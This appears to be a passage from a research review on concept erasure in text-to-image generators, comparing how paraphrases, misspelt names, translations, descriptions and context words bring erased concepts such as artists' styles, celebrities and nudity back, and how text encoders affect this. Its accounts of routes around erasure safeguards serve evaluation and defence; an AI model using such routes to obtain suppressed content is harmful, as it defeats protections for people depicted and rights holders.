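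Results for two other methods, Forget-Me-Not and Ablating Concepts, show why the plain name has to be tested first. With each method, the object still appeared in more than 80% of images from the paraphrases and more than 88% of images from the plain name. The small gap between these figures is not evidence of robustness, because neither method had erased much.

An even smaller change to a name can get around an erasure. Chen and colleagues show example pictures from MACE and from SPM, a method that adds small trained modules to the U-Net, after each had erased Van Gogh's style. The prompt with "Van Gogh" no longer produced the style, but "Vincent Gogh" brought some of it back. Fan and colleagues found that on FLUX.1, the misspelt name "Nikke" defeats an erasure that suppresses a fixed token.

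### Training on more wordings

One remedy is to train on more wordings, as EraseAnything, a method for FLUX.1 by Fan and colleagues, does by including synonyms in its training loss. Because a list of synonyms covers only the wordings its author thought of, other methods try to work without one.

Receler searches for troublesome prompts among vectors, which need not correspond to any words. It adds small modules called erasers after each cross-attention layer of the U-Net, which amount to 0.37% of the U-Net's parameters, and trains them towards the same target as ESD. Training alternates between two steps. The program first freezes the erasers and adjusts a few extra vectors, which it appends to the concept's own, so as to minimise

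‖f_edited(x, [concept; extra]) − f_old(x, concept)‖²

Here x is the noisy latent, and f_edited and f_old are the predictions of the edited and original generators. A small value means the extra vectors have brought the concept back. The program then freezes these vectors and trains the erasers to remove the concept with the vectors present.

Huang and colleagues measured what each part contributes. The rate on paraphrases was 39.4% when they trained the whole backbone with ESD's target, and 34.9% with the erasers alone. Adding the search for extra vectors to the erasers lowered it to 20.9%. Without the search, a penalty that confines the erasers to the part of the image where the concept appears lowered it to 26.3%, and the two together lowered it to 17.6%. The penalty's effect on paraphrases is surprising because its purpose was to protect the rest of the picture. Receler still drew a car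 from 62.0% of the paraphrased automobile prompts, so the search missed many of the ways to ask for one.

SAFER learns the concept from pictures. It learns a vector for an invented word that makes the generator reproduce a reference picture, such as a Van Gogh painting. It then puts this word into many prompts, finds the main direction that the prompts' vectors share, and removes that direction from the text vectors of every prompt. The method needs no list of synonyms, and a synonym loses whatever part of its vector lies along the direction. Its rate of 8.0% on synonyms was the lowest in the comparison. However, a classifier recognised the nine other classes in only 91.1% of images, against 98.6% for the original generator and 98.5% for UCE.

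Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, argue that a single keyword describes a concept poorly, since a prompt can refer to Barack Obama as "the first Black U.S. president" or a banana as "a yellow fruit that monkeys love". They instead train on varied prompts written by a language model, usually 20 per concept. But these prompts vary the context and keep the name. To erase the actor Henry Cavill, they train on prompts like "a photo of Henry Cavill smiling" and pull each one towards the same scene with an anchor such as "a man" in place of his name. None of the prompts replaces his name with a description, so they do not cover the rewordings that motivate the paper.

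They added this technique to five existing methods and erased ten celebrities at once. A vision-language model rated how closely each picture resembled the named person, and they converted the ratings to percentages. Scores should be low for the erased celebrities and high for the 15 others.

| Method | Erased, name only | Erased, varied prompts | Others, name only | Others, varied prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
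| ESD | 11.8 | 5.5 | 31.7 | 46.2 |
| UCE | 4.5 | 2.8 | 31.4 | 24.4 |
| AP | 13.6 | 6.1 | 15.0 | 51.2 |
| AGE | 18.8 | 12.6 | 7.0 | 12.6 |
| ACE | 29.5 | 13.5 | 76.7 | 75.1 |

Varied prompts improved the erasure in all five cases, and three of the methods also got better at drawing the other celebrities. But the test prompts contained the celebrities' names, so they tested these gains in new contexts, not with new wordings.

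The gains are unlikely to come from covering more versions of the name, because CLIP's causal mask keeps the vectors for "Henry" and "Cavill" the same whether the next word is "smiling" or "waving". Pham and colleagues also found that using anywhere from 5 to 50 prompts made little difference, and that very detailed scenes made the erasure worse. The benefit more likely comes from the positions after the name and from the paired anchors, which show the generator what should stay the same.

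The results for nudity are closer to a test of new wordings. Pham and colleagues trained on phrases such as "nudity man" and "nudity portrait" and tested on the 4,703 inappropriate prompts that Gandikota and colleagues also used, many of which do not mention nudity. Detections of exposed body parts fell from 377 to 212 for ESD and from 355 to 172 for AP, but rose from 39 to 49 for ACE. The gain was much smaller for the video-game character Mario when the prompt left out his name. AP's resemblance score fell only from 38.1 to 33.8.

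### Translations

*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which also uses CLIP. The benchmark covers 33 concepts: ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten cartoon and game characters, and three kinds of unsafe content (nudity, violence and disturbing images). A language model wrote about 10,000 English prompts for each concept. Moon and colleagues had a language model translate a random 1,000 of these into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese, giving 5,000 translated prompts per concept.

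The table shows the percentage of images that contained the concept. The figures for all concepts are averages over the four categories. SLD steers the generator away from the concept during image generation, without changing any weights. AC stands for Ablating Concepts. SA, short for Selective Amnesia, retrains the generator with techniques from continual learning.

| Method | All concepts, English | All concepts, translated | Unsafe content, English | Unsafe content, translated |
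|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 64.9 | 48.9 | 64.7 | 32.2 |
| SLD | 22.8 | 8.6 | 33.9 | 8.0 |
| AC | 30.1 | 19.8 | 43.8 | 17.8 |
| ESD | 14.3 | 6.9 | 34.3 | 15.9 |
| UCE | 25.0 | 11.6 | 60.3 | 24.8 |
| SA | 17.3 | 8.0 | 32.7 | 12.6 |
| Receler | 8.6 | 2.8 | 27.2 | 8.5 |
| MACE | 14.8 | 12.2 | 34.4 | 35.4 |

On average, every method leaked less with translated prompts than with English ones. Much of this difference is not due to erasure, because the original generator also produced the concepts less often from translated prompts. CLIP was trained mostly on English, so a French or German prompt gives the backbone a weaker signal.

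Dividing by the original generator's rate removes this effect. Receler left 13% of the original images in English and 6% in translation, and ESD left 22% and 14%. MACE was the only method that did worse in translation, with 25% compared with 23% in English. So for most methods, translating the prompts did not bypass the erasure. A weak signal may also be easier for an edit to suppress.

The benchmark is a mild test of translation, however, because many of its concepts are names. "Taylor Swift" is the same in all five languages, and the original generator drew celebrities slightly more often from the translated prompts (68.6%) than from the English ones (62.8%). Painters' names and most characters' names also stay the same, though Mickey Mouse becomes "Topolino" in Italian. Translation does replace the important words in prompts for unsafe content, and the original generator produced such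 content half as often from the translated prompts.

Contrary to the general trend, AC drew the erased celebrities more often from translated prompts (12.8% of images) than from English ones (2.2%). Translation changed the words around the name but not the name itself, and in CLIP the words before a name affect its vectors. An edit that fitted the name closely in English sentences might miss the shifted vectors, though Moon and colleagues do not test this explanation.

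The other exception is MACE on unsafe content. Its rate on translated prompts was 35.4%, higher than the original generator's 32.2%. This may be partly a measurement artefact, because a classifier that looks for disturbing images may also flag badly distorted ones. After erasing unsafe content, MACE scored −1.40 on how well its pictures match ordinary captions, the worst of any method, compared with 0.17 for the original generator.

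### What should change with T5 and decoder LLMs

A generator can fail to draw a concept from a foreign-language prompt because the erasure worked or because its text encoder captured little of the prompt's meaning. Which explanation is more likely should depend on the encoder.

T5-XXL is mainly an English model, so FLUX.1 should rarely draw Van Gogh's style from a prompt that names him in Chinese, even without erasure. An erasure that did nothing would therefore look successful in such a test. French and German prompts may work better than Chinese ones but worse than English ones.

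Before any erasure, a generator with a multilingual Qwen encoder should draw a concept about as readily from a Chinese prompt as from an English one, so poor encoding of Chinese no longer masks leakage through translation. If someone erases Van Gogh's style using only his English name, the erasure can affect prompts with his Chinese name, 梵高, only through what the encoder's vectors for the two names have in common.

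How similar the vectors for a painter's English and Chinese names are probably depends on which layer supplies them. The middle layers of a language model are likely to represent both names alike, since the same facts about the painter apply to both. In the last layer, a vector from a Chinese sentence mostly reflects which Chinese token is likely to follow. An English-only erasure should therefore carry over to Chinese prompts less well in a generator like Qwen-Image, which uses the last layer, than in one that averages all layers.

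The later blocks of Qwen-Image's backbone rely on the template tokens in much the same way for Chinese and English prompts, so editing those blocks might erase a concept in both languages. An edit to the text vectors would have to cover each language separately.

The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark includes no Chinese prompts and no generator with T5 or a decoder LLM, so it cannot show whether erasing a concept from such a generator in English also erases it in Chinese. A suitable test would edit Z-Image or Qwen-Image using only English prompts, erase concepts whose names differ between the two languages, and report how often the original and edited generators produce each concept when prompted in each language.

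## Description, association and world knowledge: prompts that never name the concept

A user can get a picture of the Eiffel Tower without using its name or any nickname. A description lists visible features, such as "a tall iron lattice tower". An association names the concept's usual surroundings, as "jockey", "saddle" and "racetrack" do for a horse. An inference depends on a fact, as in "the landmark built for the 1889 Paris fair". These three kinds of prompt differ in how much the text encoder has to contribute.

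A description requires little of the encoder, which only has to represent ordinary visual words such as "tall", "iron" and "lattice". If the image then shows the Eiffel Tower rather than a radio mast, the association probably comes from the backbone, because so many of the lattice towers in its training images were the Eiffel Tower.

When a prompt implies a horse only by association, as "jockey" does, either the text encoder or the image backbone could supply the horse. The vector for "jockey" may already carry some information about horses, because the two words often appear together in the encoder's training text or captions. The backbone can also learn to draw a horse from "jockey" without that information, because pictures of jockeys nearly always include horses.

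Prompts that require an inference, such as identifying the Eiffel Tower from a mention of the 1889 fair, depend mostly on the encoder. The backbone was probably trained on few captions about the fair, so the encoder, or a language model that rewrites the prompt, has to supply the connection. If language-model encoders make erasure harder because of the world knowledge they contain, the effect should be largest for these prompts. Prompts that describe the concept should leak about equally with any encoder.

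### Descriptions of objects, logos and faces

Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, tested five erasure methods on 206 concepts. Four of the methods were tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which uses only CLIP. ChatGPT wrote five short and five long descriptions of each concept without naming it. One description of a dog mentions a loyal companion, eager for a walk, with a wagging tail. Human judges checked that the descriptions matched their concepts. Each prompt was used to generate 30 images, which a classifier checked for the concept.

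The table gives the percentage of images that still showed the object, averaged over 79 everyday objects.

| Method | Name | Synonym or nickname | Short description | Long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 94.3 | 59.1 | 70.7 | 76.8 |
| ESD | 10.3 | 17.9 | 32.4 | 38.3 |
| UCE | 17.4 | 19.9 | 22.0 | 26.2 |
| MACE | 1.4 | 9.5 | 23.6 | 29.5 |

MACE seems to erase a concept almost perfectly when the prompt names it, but with long descriptions, 38% of the images that the original generator would have produced still appeared, compared with 50% for ESD. With all three methods, long descriptions produced the concept more often than short ones. This fits how cross-attention edits work, because the vectors for "wagging" and "playful" are probably not close to the one for "dog", so the edit barely changes them.

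A low rate after erasure can partly reflect a low rate in the original generator. The original generator drew the right logo from only 20.0% of short descriptions, and MACE reduced this to 13.1%, which is still about two thirds of the original rate. For unsafe images produced from long descriptions, ESD reduced the rate from 39.4% to 29.3%, leaving about three quarters of them.

Celebrities rarely appear when a prompt describes them without naming them. The original generator drew the right person from 89.7% of prompts with the name, 4.0% of short descriptions and 7.5% of long ones, probably because a few sentences about someone's hair and build fit thousands of people. Since these rates were already low before erasure, low rates afterward are not evidence that the erasure worked. A text encoder that can link biographical facts to a person is a greater risk to someone who wants their face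 removed, because a phrase like "the first Black U.S. president" fits only one person.

Many of these prompts combine description with association. One for Van Gogh lists sunflowers, cypress trees and thick brushwork, and also names Arles and Saint-Rémy, which helps only if some part of the generator links those places with him.

### Characters from films and games

Fictional characters are easier to describe than real people because their designers gave them a few striking features. In *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested 50 of them, from Mario to Elsa, on unedited generators. Playground v2.5, which uses CLIP encoders, drew about 30 of the 50 from their names. It drew about 24 from GPT-4 descriptions of around 60 words that left out the name, and 21 on average in another experiment. GPT-4V judged the images and agreed with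 human judges 82.5% of the time.

Much shorter prompts, such as "videogame, plumber" for Mario, also worked. He and colleagues ranked keywords by how often they appear with a character's name in several large text collections. Five keywords from LAION, a collection of captioned web images, did almost as well as a full description, and 20 did better. In most of their tests, keywords from LAION worked better than those from text-only collections, including C4, the web text on which Google trained T5. The generator seems to have learned these links from captions rather than from general text. But CLIP also learned from captions, so the result doesn't show whether the encoder or the backbone holds the links.

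A system that rewrites prompts can itself create this problem. He and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite the names under instructions adapted from those of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E, which forbid copyrighted characters. The rewritten prompt for Mario left out his name but described a man with a bushy moustache, a red cap and blue overalls. After rewriting, 14 of the 50 characters still appeared. The prompt enhancer of Qwen-Image-2.0 could undo a name-based erasure in the same way.

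Another experiment by He and colleagues suggests that a character's name and its description have partly the same effect on the picture, although they share few words. A negative prompt replaces the empty prompt in the guidance formula, which moves the picture away from whatever the negative prompt mentions. When they used the character's name as the negative prompt, the number of characters drawn from descriptions fell from 21 to 10, and the pictures fitted the general request as well as before.

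### Context words and their neighbours

To study associations, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, erased horse, dog, cat, bear and castle, one at a time, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 13 methods. They collected LAION captions that contain the concept's name and kept the words that typically accompany it, leaving out the name and its variants. For a castle, these words include "moat", "turret" and "drawbridge". They combined such words into 100 to 235 prompts per concept and used a CLIP classifier to give each picture one of 65 labels.

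The indirect recovery rate is the share of pictures from prompts that never name the erased concept that still received its label. Before any erasure, it was 96.0% for cats, 85.5% for bears and 75.5% for horses, but 27.0% for dogs and 9.5% for castles. So the surroundings alone almost guarantee some concepts but not others.

The same study measured how erasure affected related concepts, which Wang and colleagues call neighbours. These are concepts that produce similar activations inside the backbone, such as donkey and zebra for horse. It used unrelated concepts, such as cactus and jellyfish, as controls. For both groups, the score is how often the classifier recognised the concept after erasure, as a percentage of how often it did before.

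The table shows results for seven of the 13 methods, averaged over the five concepts. SEOT alters the prompt's vectors at generation time. RECE builds on UCE and searches for vectors that bring the concept back. AdvUnlearn and STEREO train against such attacks. The figure for ESD on context prompts is the average of the five separate results.

| Method | Concept still drawn when named (%) | Concept drawn from context words (%) | Neighbours preserved (%) |
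|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 100.0 | 58.7 | 100.0 |
| UCE | 19.4 | 10.5 | 88.6 |
| SEOT | 17.4 | 24.5 | 85.1 |
| ESD | 19.3 | 20.9 | 80.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.5 | 9.0 | 71.5 |
| SLD | 0.4 | 0.5 | 58.8 |
| RECE | 0.6 | 3.0 | 56.1 |
| STEREO | 0.2 | 3.5 | 18.0 |

None of the 13 methods got the named concept below 10% while preserving more than 80% of the neighbours. STEREO nearly stopped the leakage through context words, but the generator lost most of its ability to draw related concepts. SEOT preserved the neighbours but still leaked the concept. Every method except STEREO preserved more than 85% of the controls, so the damage falls mainly on related concepts.

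The recovery rates are noisy. When Wang and colleagues added five more concepts, the original generator drew butterflies for 12.2% of the context prompts, and the generator that ESD had edited to remove butterflies drew them for 28.9%, even though erasure should not make them more common. Edited generators may draw vaguer pictures that the classifier mislabels, or the prompts may be too weak a test for this concept.

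Wang and colleagues explain the trade-off by the overlap between concepts. Each prompt for a horse produces a point in the space of the backbone's activations, and together these points fill a region. The overlap κ is the fraction of that region that other concepts also occupy. They estimated κ with 50 prompts per concept, by counting how many of a concept's points lie about as close to a neighbouring concept's point as they typically do to each other. The estimate was 0.89 for dog, 0.82 for bear, 0.81 for horse, 0.77 for cat and 0.27 for castle.

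From this they derive a minimum for the damage. Suppose that after the erasure no prompt draws a horse with a probability above ε. A prompt that used to draw one with near certainty has then lost at least 1 − ε in probability. Assume also that the probability can change by at most L for each unit that the activations move. The activations for that prompt must then have moved by at least (1 − ε) / L. Other concepts share a fraction κ of the region, so prompts for them move as well:

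average movement for other concepts ≥ κ · (1 − ε) / L

Perfect erasure (ε = 0) would thus cost something whenever κ is above zero, and twice the overlap would mean twice the minimum damage.

The last step of this proof is weak because it assumes that at least a fraction κ of all prompts for other concepts fall in the shared region, while κ only measures how much of the horse region is shared. With κ = 0.81, about four out of five prompts for all other concepts, including unrelated ones such as teapots, would have to produce activations in the horse region. That is believable for ponies and perhaps for donkeys, so the inequality is better read as a statement about closely related concepts than as a general limit on erasure.

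The experiments support the weaker reading. STEREO preserved 32.0% of the neighbours for castle, 27.6% for cat, 14.7% for horse, 13.8% for bear and 1.8% for dog, which is exactly the order of increasing κ. The trend is the same but much flatter for the five added concepts, where preservation averaged over four methods fell only from 65.0% for snake (κ = 0.37) to 58.8% for car (κ = 0.83).

Wang and colleagues also found that whether the overlap already exists in the text vectors depends on the encoder. In the CLIP vectors of Stable Diffusion XL, a larger successor of version 1.4, all ten concepts except castle overlapped completely with others. In the T5 vectors of FLUX.1 [schnell], none of the five concepts overlapped with others at any of the four layers they checked. The nearest concepts in T5 were sensible, such as puppy for dog and pony for horse, but they lay 1.6 to 3 times further away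 than the limit for counting as neighbours. Within whole sentences, then, T5 places related things near each other much better than the single-word search that returned "deer" for "nude" would suggest.

The cleaner separation in T5 did not make erasure cleaner. After Wang and colleagues used ESD to erase dogs, the named concept survived in 25% of images on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 23% on Stable Diffusion XL and 22% on FLUX.1. Preservation of neighbouring concepts was 93.5%, 77.1% and 35.6% respectively, while controls on FLUX.1 stayed at 96.9%. So the backbone can tie dogs to puppies even when the encoder keeps them apart. The three experiments changed different sets of weights, though, so the type of edit may explain part of the difference.

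Wang and colleagues present their comparison of encoders as descriptive, not causal. This caution is justified, because they averaged the text vectors differently from the backbone's activations, and CLIP and T5 came from different generators. A more important limitation for leakage is that all their T5 prompts contained the concept's name. They showed that context prompts ("jockey", "saddle") lie near horse prompts in a two-dimensional projection, but only for CLIP. Their result is therefore relevant to the damage to related concepts, but it doesn't show whether T5 makes it harder or easier to generate a horse by describing its surroundings.

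### Figurative language

An idiom resembles an inference because its words do not literally describe what the user wants to see. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its faster Turbo version, which both use T5, with five multimodal large language models, each of which handles language and generates the image in a single system.

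One of the prompts used by Leng and colleagues is a coarse English idiom that calls a place a filthy hole. Both versions of Stable Diffusion drew the literal words or a hole. Two of the multimodal models, Janus and VILA-U, drew dirty and decaying surroundings. They conclude that diffusion models match surface words while multimodal models reason about meaning.

One prompt and four models are weak evidence for that conclusion, and another experiment in the same work suggests a simpler explanation. Leng and colleagues took 50 prompts from an internet forum and wrote a harmless version of each. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced damaged pictures, with garbled text or meaningless patches, for 80.0% of the originals and 75.5% of the harmless versions. Bagel, another multimodal model, did so for 4.5% and 4.0%. Stable Diffusion 3.5 evidently handles informal forum language of any kind badly, so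 its failure on the idiom need not come from T5 encoding the phrase literally.

The wider comparison doesn't isolate the encoder either. On one set of long unsafe prompts, a moderation classifier flagged 28.0% of the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 20.0% of those from the Turbo version and between 30.0% and 61.3% of those from the multimodal models. Leng and colleagues later added FLUX.1 [schnell], which also uses T5. On the long prompts, a different classifier flagged 35.0% of its images, compared with 31.3% for Janus and 38.3% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. They write that multimodal models remain more prone to unsafe images, which is true of most of them but not of Janus in this test.

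Their results for Chinese are clearer. With Chinese translations of the long prompts, neither version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced any unsafe images, because the pictures were damaged or unrelated to the prompt. Janus, Janus Pro and VILA-U produced unsafe images in 18% to 24% of cases. One would expect this if T5 captures little of a Chinese prompt, but the multimodal models also differ from Stable Diffusion in training data and in how they make pictures. The study shows that some newer systems can produce a concept from prompts that don't elicit it in older ones. Nobody had erased concepts from any of these models, so the study can't show how well erasure would prevent this.

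### Facts the encoder has to know

An encoder can link "the landmark built for the 1889 Paris fair" to the Eiffel Tower only if it has learned the connection and includes it in its vectors. A comparison of encoders by Li, Yang and colleagues suggests that the second step is harder, because Qwen3-8B could answer far more about a caption than could be recovered from its vectors.

*Think-Then-Generate* (2026) trains the language model, instead of freezing it, to reason about the prompt and rewrite it. The backbone then receives the vectors of the rewritten prompt. A later stage trains both networks together and rewards good pictures. According to the paper, the method activates more of the world knowledge that the language model already had.

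A language model that rewrites prompts might help an erasure. If it turns "the landmark built for the 1889 Paris fair" into "the Eiffel Tower", an edit tied to the name can act on the prompt. The risk that the tower still appears is greater when the rewriter adds a description of it without the name, as GPT-4 did with Mario.

Steering could test whether a T5 generator connects a fact with a picture. *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) describes a method for FLUX.1 that leaves the weights unchanged and subtracts a direction for the concept from the text states inside the backbone during generation. If a direction computed from the tower's name also weakened the tower in the image when the prompt gave only the fact, the representations of the name and the fact would have something in common by the time the backbone had processed them. The test would not show whether T5 or the backbone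 made the connection.

Benchmarks of world knowledge could settle such questions, but most compare complete products. *Beyond Words and Pixels* (2025) introduces PicWorld, 1,100 prompts that require unstated knowledge about the world or physical cause and effect. All 17 generators tested fell short, to varying degrees. *WorldGenBench* (2025) tests knowledge together with implicit reasoning and scores the pictures against checklists. A difference between two generators' scores on either benchmark could come from the encoder, the backbone, the training captions or a hidden prompt rewriter.

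*TextTIGER* (2025), a method for refining prompts about particular people and things, uses image generators chosen by text encoder. It tests FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image, and adds Dreamlike, which uses CLIP, and PixArt, which uses T5. Qwen-Image accepts prompts of up to 4,096 tokens, eight times the limit for T5, so a user or rewriter can spell out far more facts. The five generators also differ in much more than their encoders.

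Wang, Ge and colleagues kept the backbone fixed and swapped the text encoders, but they measured how well images followed demanding prompts, not whether the generator knew unstated facts. A direct test would compare their generators on prompts that name a landmark and prompts that only give a fact about it. If the fact-only prompts produce the landmark with a decoder LLM as the encoder but not with T5, the encoder supplied the link between the fact and the landmark.

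### Is a drawn horse a failure?

After someone erases "horse" from a generator, it may still draw a horse when a user asks for a large hoofed animal with a long mane, a saddle and a jockey. One can see this as a failed erasure or as a correct response to the prompt.

Those who call it a failure when a description still produces an erased concept can argue that people want erasure because of the picture. An actor who doesn't want a generator to reproduce her face has no reason to care which words produced it. Wang and colleagues' definition of erasure reflects this view, requiring that the concept stay rare for every possible prompt. Copyright law tends to treat fictional characters similarly. In He and colleagues' simplified account, a character is a combination of distinctive features, and the name is not needed. They mention a case in China in which an image service was held liable for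 pictures of the superhero Ultraman.

On the other view, the erasure removed the link between the word "horse" and the picture, and the user rebuilt the picture from a mane, a saddle and a jockey, harmless parts that nobody had erased. A generator that cannot combine these into a horse must have lost one of them, so it will also fail on donkeys, polo matches and cowboys. Kim and Qi's definition, under which erasure concerns prompts that include the concept, is closer to this view.

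Asking how much the picture adds to the prompt resolves much of the disagreement. Any plumber would satisfy the prompt "videogame, plumber". When the generator draws Mario, it adds a particular moustache, cap and pair of overalls that the user did not request, so it fails even when judged only on following the prompt. He et al. avoided most of these cases by combining prompt rewriting with negative prompts. This reduced the number of characters that appeared from about 30 to 4, while the score for general features such as "cartoon mouse" rose from 0.75 to 0.81. *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization* (2024) pursues the same goal with the same two scores, one for recognisable characters and one for what the user asked for.

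When a prompt implies a horse by mentioning a jockey, the model has no good substitute, because hardly any other animal fits the request. In such cases I think the model should follow the prompt if the erased concept is an ordinary object, but fail to if the picture itself does the harm, as with nudity or a real person's face. A prompt that refers to the Eiffel Tower as a landmark from 1889 should be covered by any erasure meant to remove the tower, because the phrase works as a name: it identifies one building without describing features from which the model could assemble it.

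A concept's boundary can depend on a small detail. The first version of Mickey Mouse, from *Steamboat Willie*, had no white gloves and is in the public domain, but He et al. note that legal commentators expect a picture of the later, gloved mouse to infringe. Anyone erasing "Mickey Mouse" has to decide whether to erase the earlier version too.

The two main studies in this field disagree about which words belong to an erased concept. *EMMA* treats "kitten" as another word for "cat", so a generator that still draws kittens after the erasure of cats has failed. Wang and colleagues instead treat "kitten" as a neighbour of "cat" and count the loss of kittens as damage. Their neighbours for "horse" include mares, stallions and foals, and those for "dog" include puppies, beagles and labradors. Mares alone account for 0.78 of the 0.81 overlap they measured for horses.

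STEREO's worst result came after it erased dogs, when the generator kept 1.8% of its ability to draw neighbouring concepts. The loss of beagles is a success for someone who wanted no dogs at all. But the loss of donkeys and zebras is damage, and so is the drop to 27% in the unrelated controls after STEREO erased horses. An average over mares and zebras combines intended and unintended losses, so it can make a thorough erasure look worse than a superficial one.

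## How much of the leakage is the encoder's doing

People who blame the text encoder for leakage usually reason as follows:

1. An erasure acts on the wordings that its developers used in training.
2. A language-model encoder gives many other wordings vectors that evoke the same concept.
3. The image backbone can still draw the concept.
4. So the concept returns when someone uses one of the other wordings.

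The argument applies equally to CLIP. The unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose only text encoder is CLIP, drew everyday objects from 71% of the short descriptions that Wei, Nakashima and Garcia gave it. Blaming language models in particular also requires showing either that more wordings evoke the concept with them than with CLIP, or that an edit blocks a smaller share of those wordings. Only a comparison that changes nothing but the encoder can test this.

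### How far an erasure reaches beyond its training wordings

Even in CLIP generators, the effect of an erasure spreads from its training wordings to nearby ones and then fades, so the claim that it acts only on the training wordings is too strong. How far the effect spreads depends heavily on the method. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, SLD stopped nearly all leakage through context words, while SEOT stopped far less, even though both were used with the same encoder. The claim is most accurate for methods that leave related concepts intact, which are the ones people would most like to use.

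### What a language model's vectors add

Kaplan and colleagues provide the best evidence that a language-model encoder can change the picture by itself. They collected 110 prompts in which the context settles the meaning of an ambiguous word but the generator still draws the wrong thing. Given "a standing zebra to the right of a city bus station", for example, FLUX.1 drew a pedestrian crossing. In 93% of cases, the generator drew the wrong object even when given only the ambiguous item's vectors from the encoded full sentence. When the prompt was just "standing zebra", it drew the animal.

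They then replaced the item's vectors with those from the short phrase and left the backbone unchanged. Misreadings fell from 94% to 14% on FLUX.1 [schnell] and from 79% to 20% on FLUX.1 [dev]. So T5 had moved enough of "bus station" into the vectors for "zebra" to change the picture. In the same way, a saddle and a racetrack could add something of a horse to the vector for "jockey". But Kaplan and colleagues chose these prompts because they fail and report the repair only for the two FLUX models, so the result does not show that CLIP mixes words less.

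The comparison by Kaplan and colleagues suggests that CLIP is worse than language-model encoders at keeping a concept in the tokens of its name. This runs against a common argument that language-model encoders spread a concept over many positions, where an edit to its name misses it. With T5, and with Gemma, the decoder LLM in a generator called SANA, more than 89% of items had at least one token of their own that could produce them. In SDXL-Turbo, which uses CLIP, most of the information was in a single marker token that stands for the whole prompt, and the tokens of the words themselves were weak. Farashah and colleagues measured the effect on erasure in Stable Diffusion 1.4, where an edit trained only on the concept's own words left an attack success rate of 11.76%, against 1.14% for one trained on all positions. Text encoders in general therefore have this problem. Decoder LLMs may be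 easier to edit by position than T5, because Gemma always put an item's meaning in the item's last token.

The case for blaming language models is stronger for leaks that depend on knowledge or languages CLIP lacks than for leaks through associations, which the backbone can learn from pictures. When Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues prompted with context words alone, unedited FLUX.1 drew a dog 26.5% of the time and Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew one 27.0% of the time. After erasure with ESD, context words brought back cats less often on FLUX.1 than on Stable Diffusion 1.4 (9.5% against 38.0%) but castles more often (20.0% against 6.5%). If T5 made such leaks worse for every concept, both should have come back more often on FLUX.1.

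### Whether the backbone can still draw the concept

If a backbone never learned to draw a concept well, little of that concept can leak. Farashah and colleagues ran unedited generators on MMA, Ring-A-Bell and P4D, three sets of prompts made with attack tools to elicit nudity. The table gives the percentage of images that NudeNet and LlavaGuard each counted as successful attacks. NudeNet detects exposed body parts, and LlavaGuard is a vision-language model trained to rate images for safety.

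| Unedited generator | Judge | MMA | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | NudeNet | 93.20 | 98.13 | 86.40 | 92.58 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | NudeNet | 43.30 | 37.97 | 47.11 | 42.79 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | NudeNet | 67.90 | 72.15 | 58.68 | 66.24 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | LlavaGuard | 11.50 | 46.84 | 20.66 | 26.33 |

Stable Diffusion 3.5 has T5 but produced nudity less than half as often as version 1.4. This is only weak evidence against the encoder argument, because so much else changed between the two generators. Stability AI's paper on Stable Diffusion 3, *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), describes a new training objective, a new transformer backbone and a filter that removed explicit images before training. Fan and colleagues point to the same changes of objective, backbone and encoder in FLUX.

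Stability AI also replaced half of the training captions with ones written by a vision-language model. To measure the effect, it trained two otherwise identical generators, one on the original captions and one on the mixture. On GenEval, a test of simple compositions, the overall success rate rose from 43.27% to 49.78%, and the rate for placing objects correctly from 6.50% to 18.00%. Someone comparing an old generator with a new one could easily mistakenly credit this gain to T5.

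The attack prompts also give the newer generators an advantage, because prompts optimised against CLIP carry over poorly to FLUX, as Jiang and colleagues report. A low score on these collections is therefore weak evidence of what a generator will produce when an ordinary user describes what they want.

Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 make a more useful comparison. Both use T5-XXL and the same small CLIP encoder, yet their average NudeNet rates differ by 23 points. That is nearly half the gap between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3.5, and T5 can't explain it. Part of the difference comes from detector error. Farashah and colleagues checked images that NudeNet had flagged from an edited FLUX.1 and found clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs. When they used LlavaGuard instead on images from the unedited FLUX.1, the rate on MMA fell from 67.90% to 11.50%. They did not use LlavaGuard on the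 other two generators, so the true order of the three is uncertain.

The same pair can also be used to test the reverse of an encoder swap, keeping the encoders fixed and changing the backbone. Farashah and colleagues edited the encoders of Stable Diffusion 3.5, then loaded the ones it shares with FLUX.1 into that model without further training. The attack success rate, measured with NudeNet, was 7.49% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 24.51% on FLUX.1, or 18% and 37% of the rates before the edit. Even with the detector's mistakes, this suggests that the backbone affects how much an encoder edit achieves.

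### Experiments that change only the encoder

The simplest way to isolate an encoder's contribution in a finished generator is to switch it off. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 3 to allow this by dropping each of its three encoders at random 46.3% of the time. If the drops were independent, the backbone received all three encoders together in only about 15% of training examples (0.537³), so it was often trained without T5. At generation time, the researchers replaced T5's vectors with zeros and asked people to compare the resulting pictures with the complete generator's. A win rate of 50% means that the raters had no preference.

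| What the raters judged | Win rate without T5 |
|---|---|
| Visual quality | 50% |
| Following the prompt | 46% |
| Written text in the image | 38% |

So the two CLIP encoders can handle ordinary prompts mostly without T5. T5 clearly helped only with long written text and highly detailed scene descriptions. But a user would also use detailed description to ask for an erased concept without naming it, so the small average loss may understate how much T5 adds to leakage.

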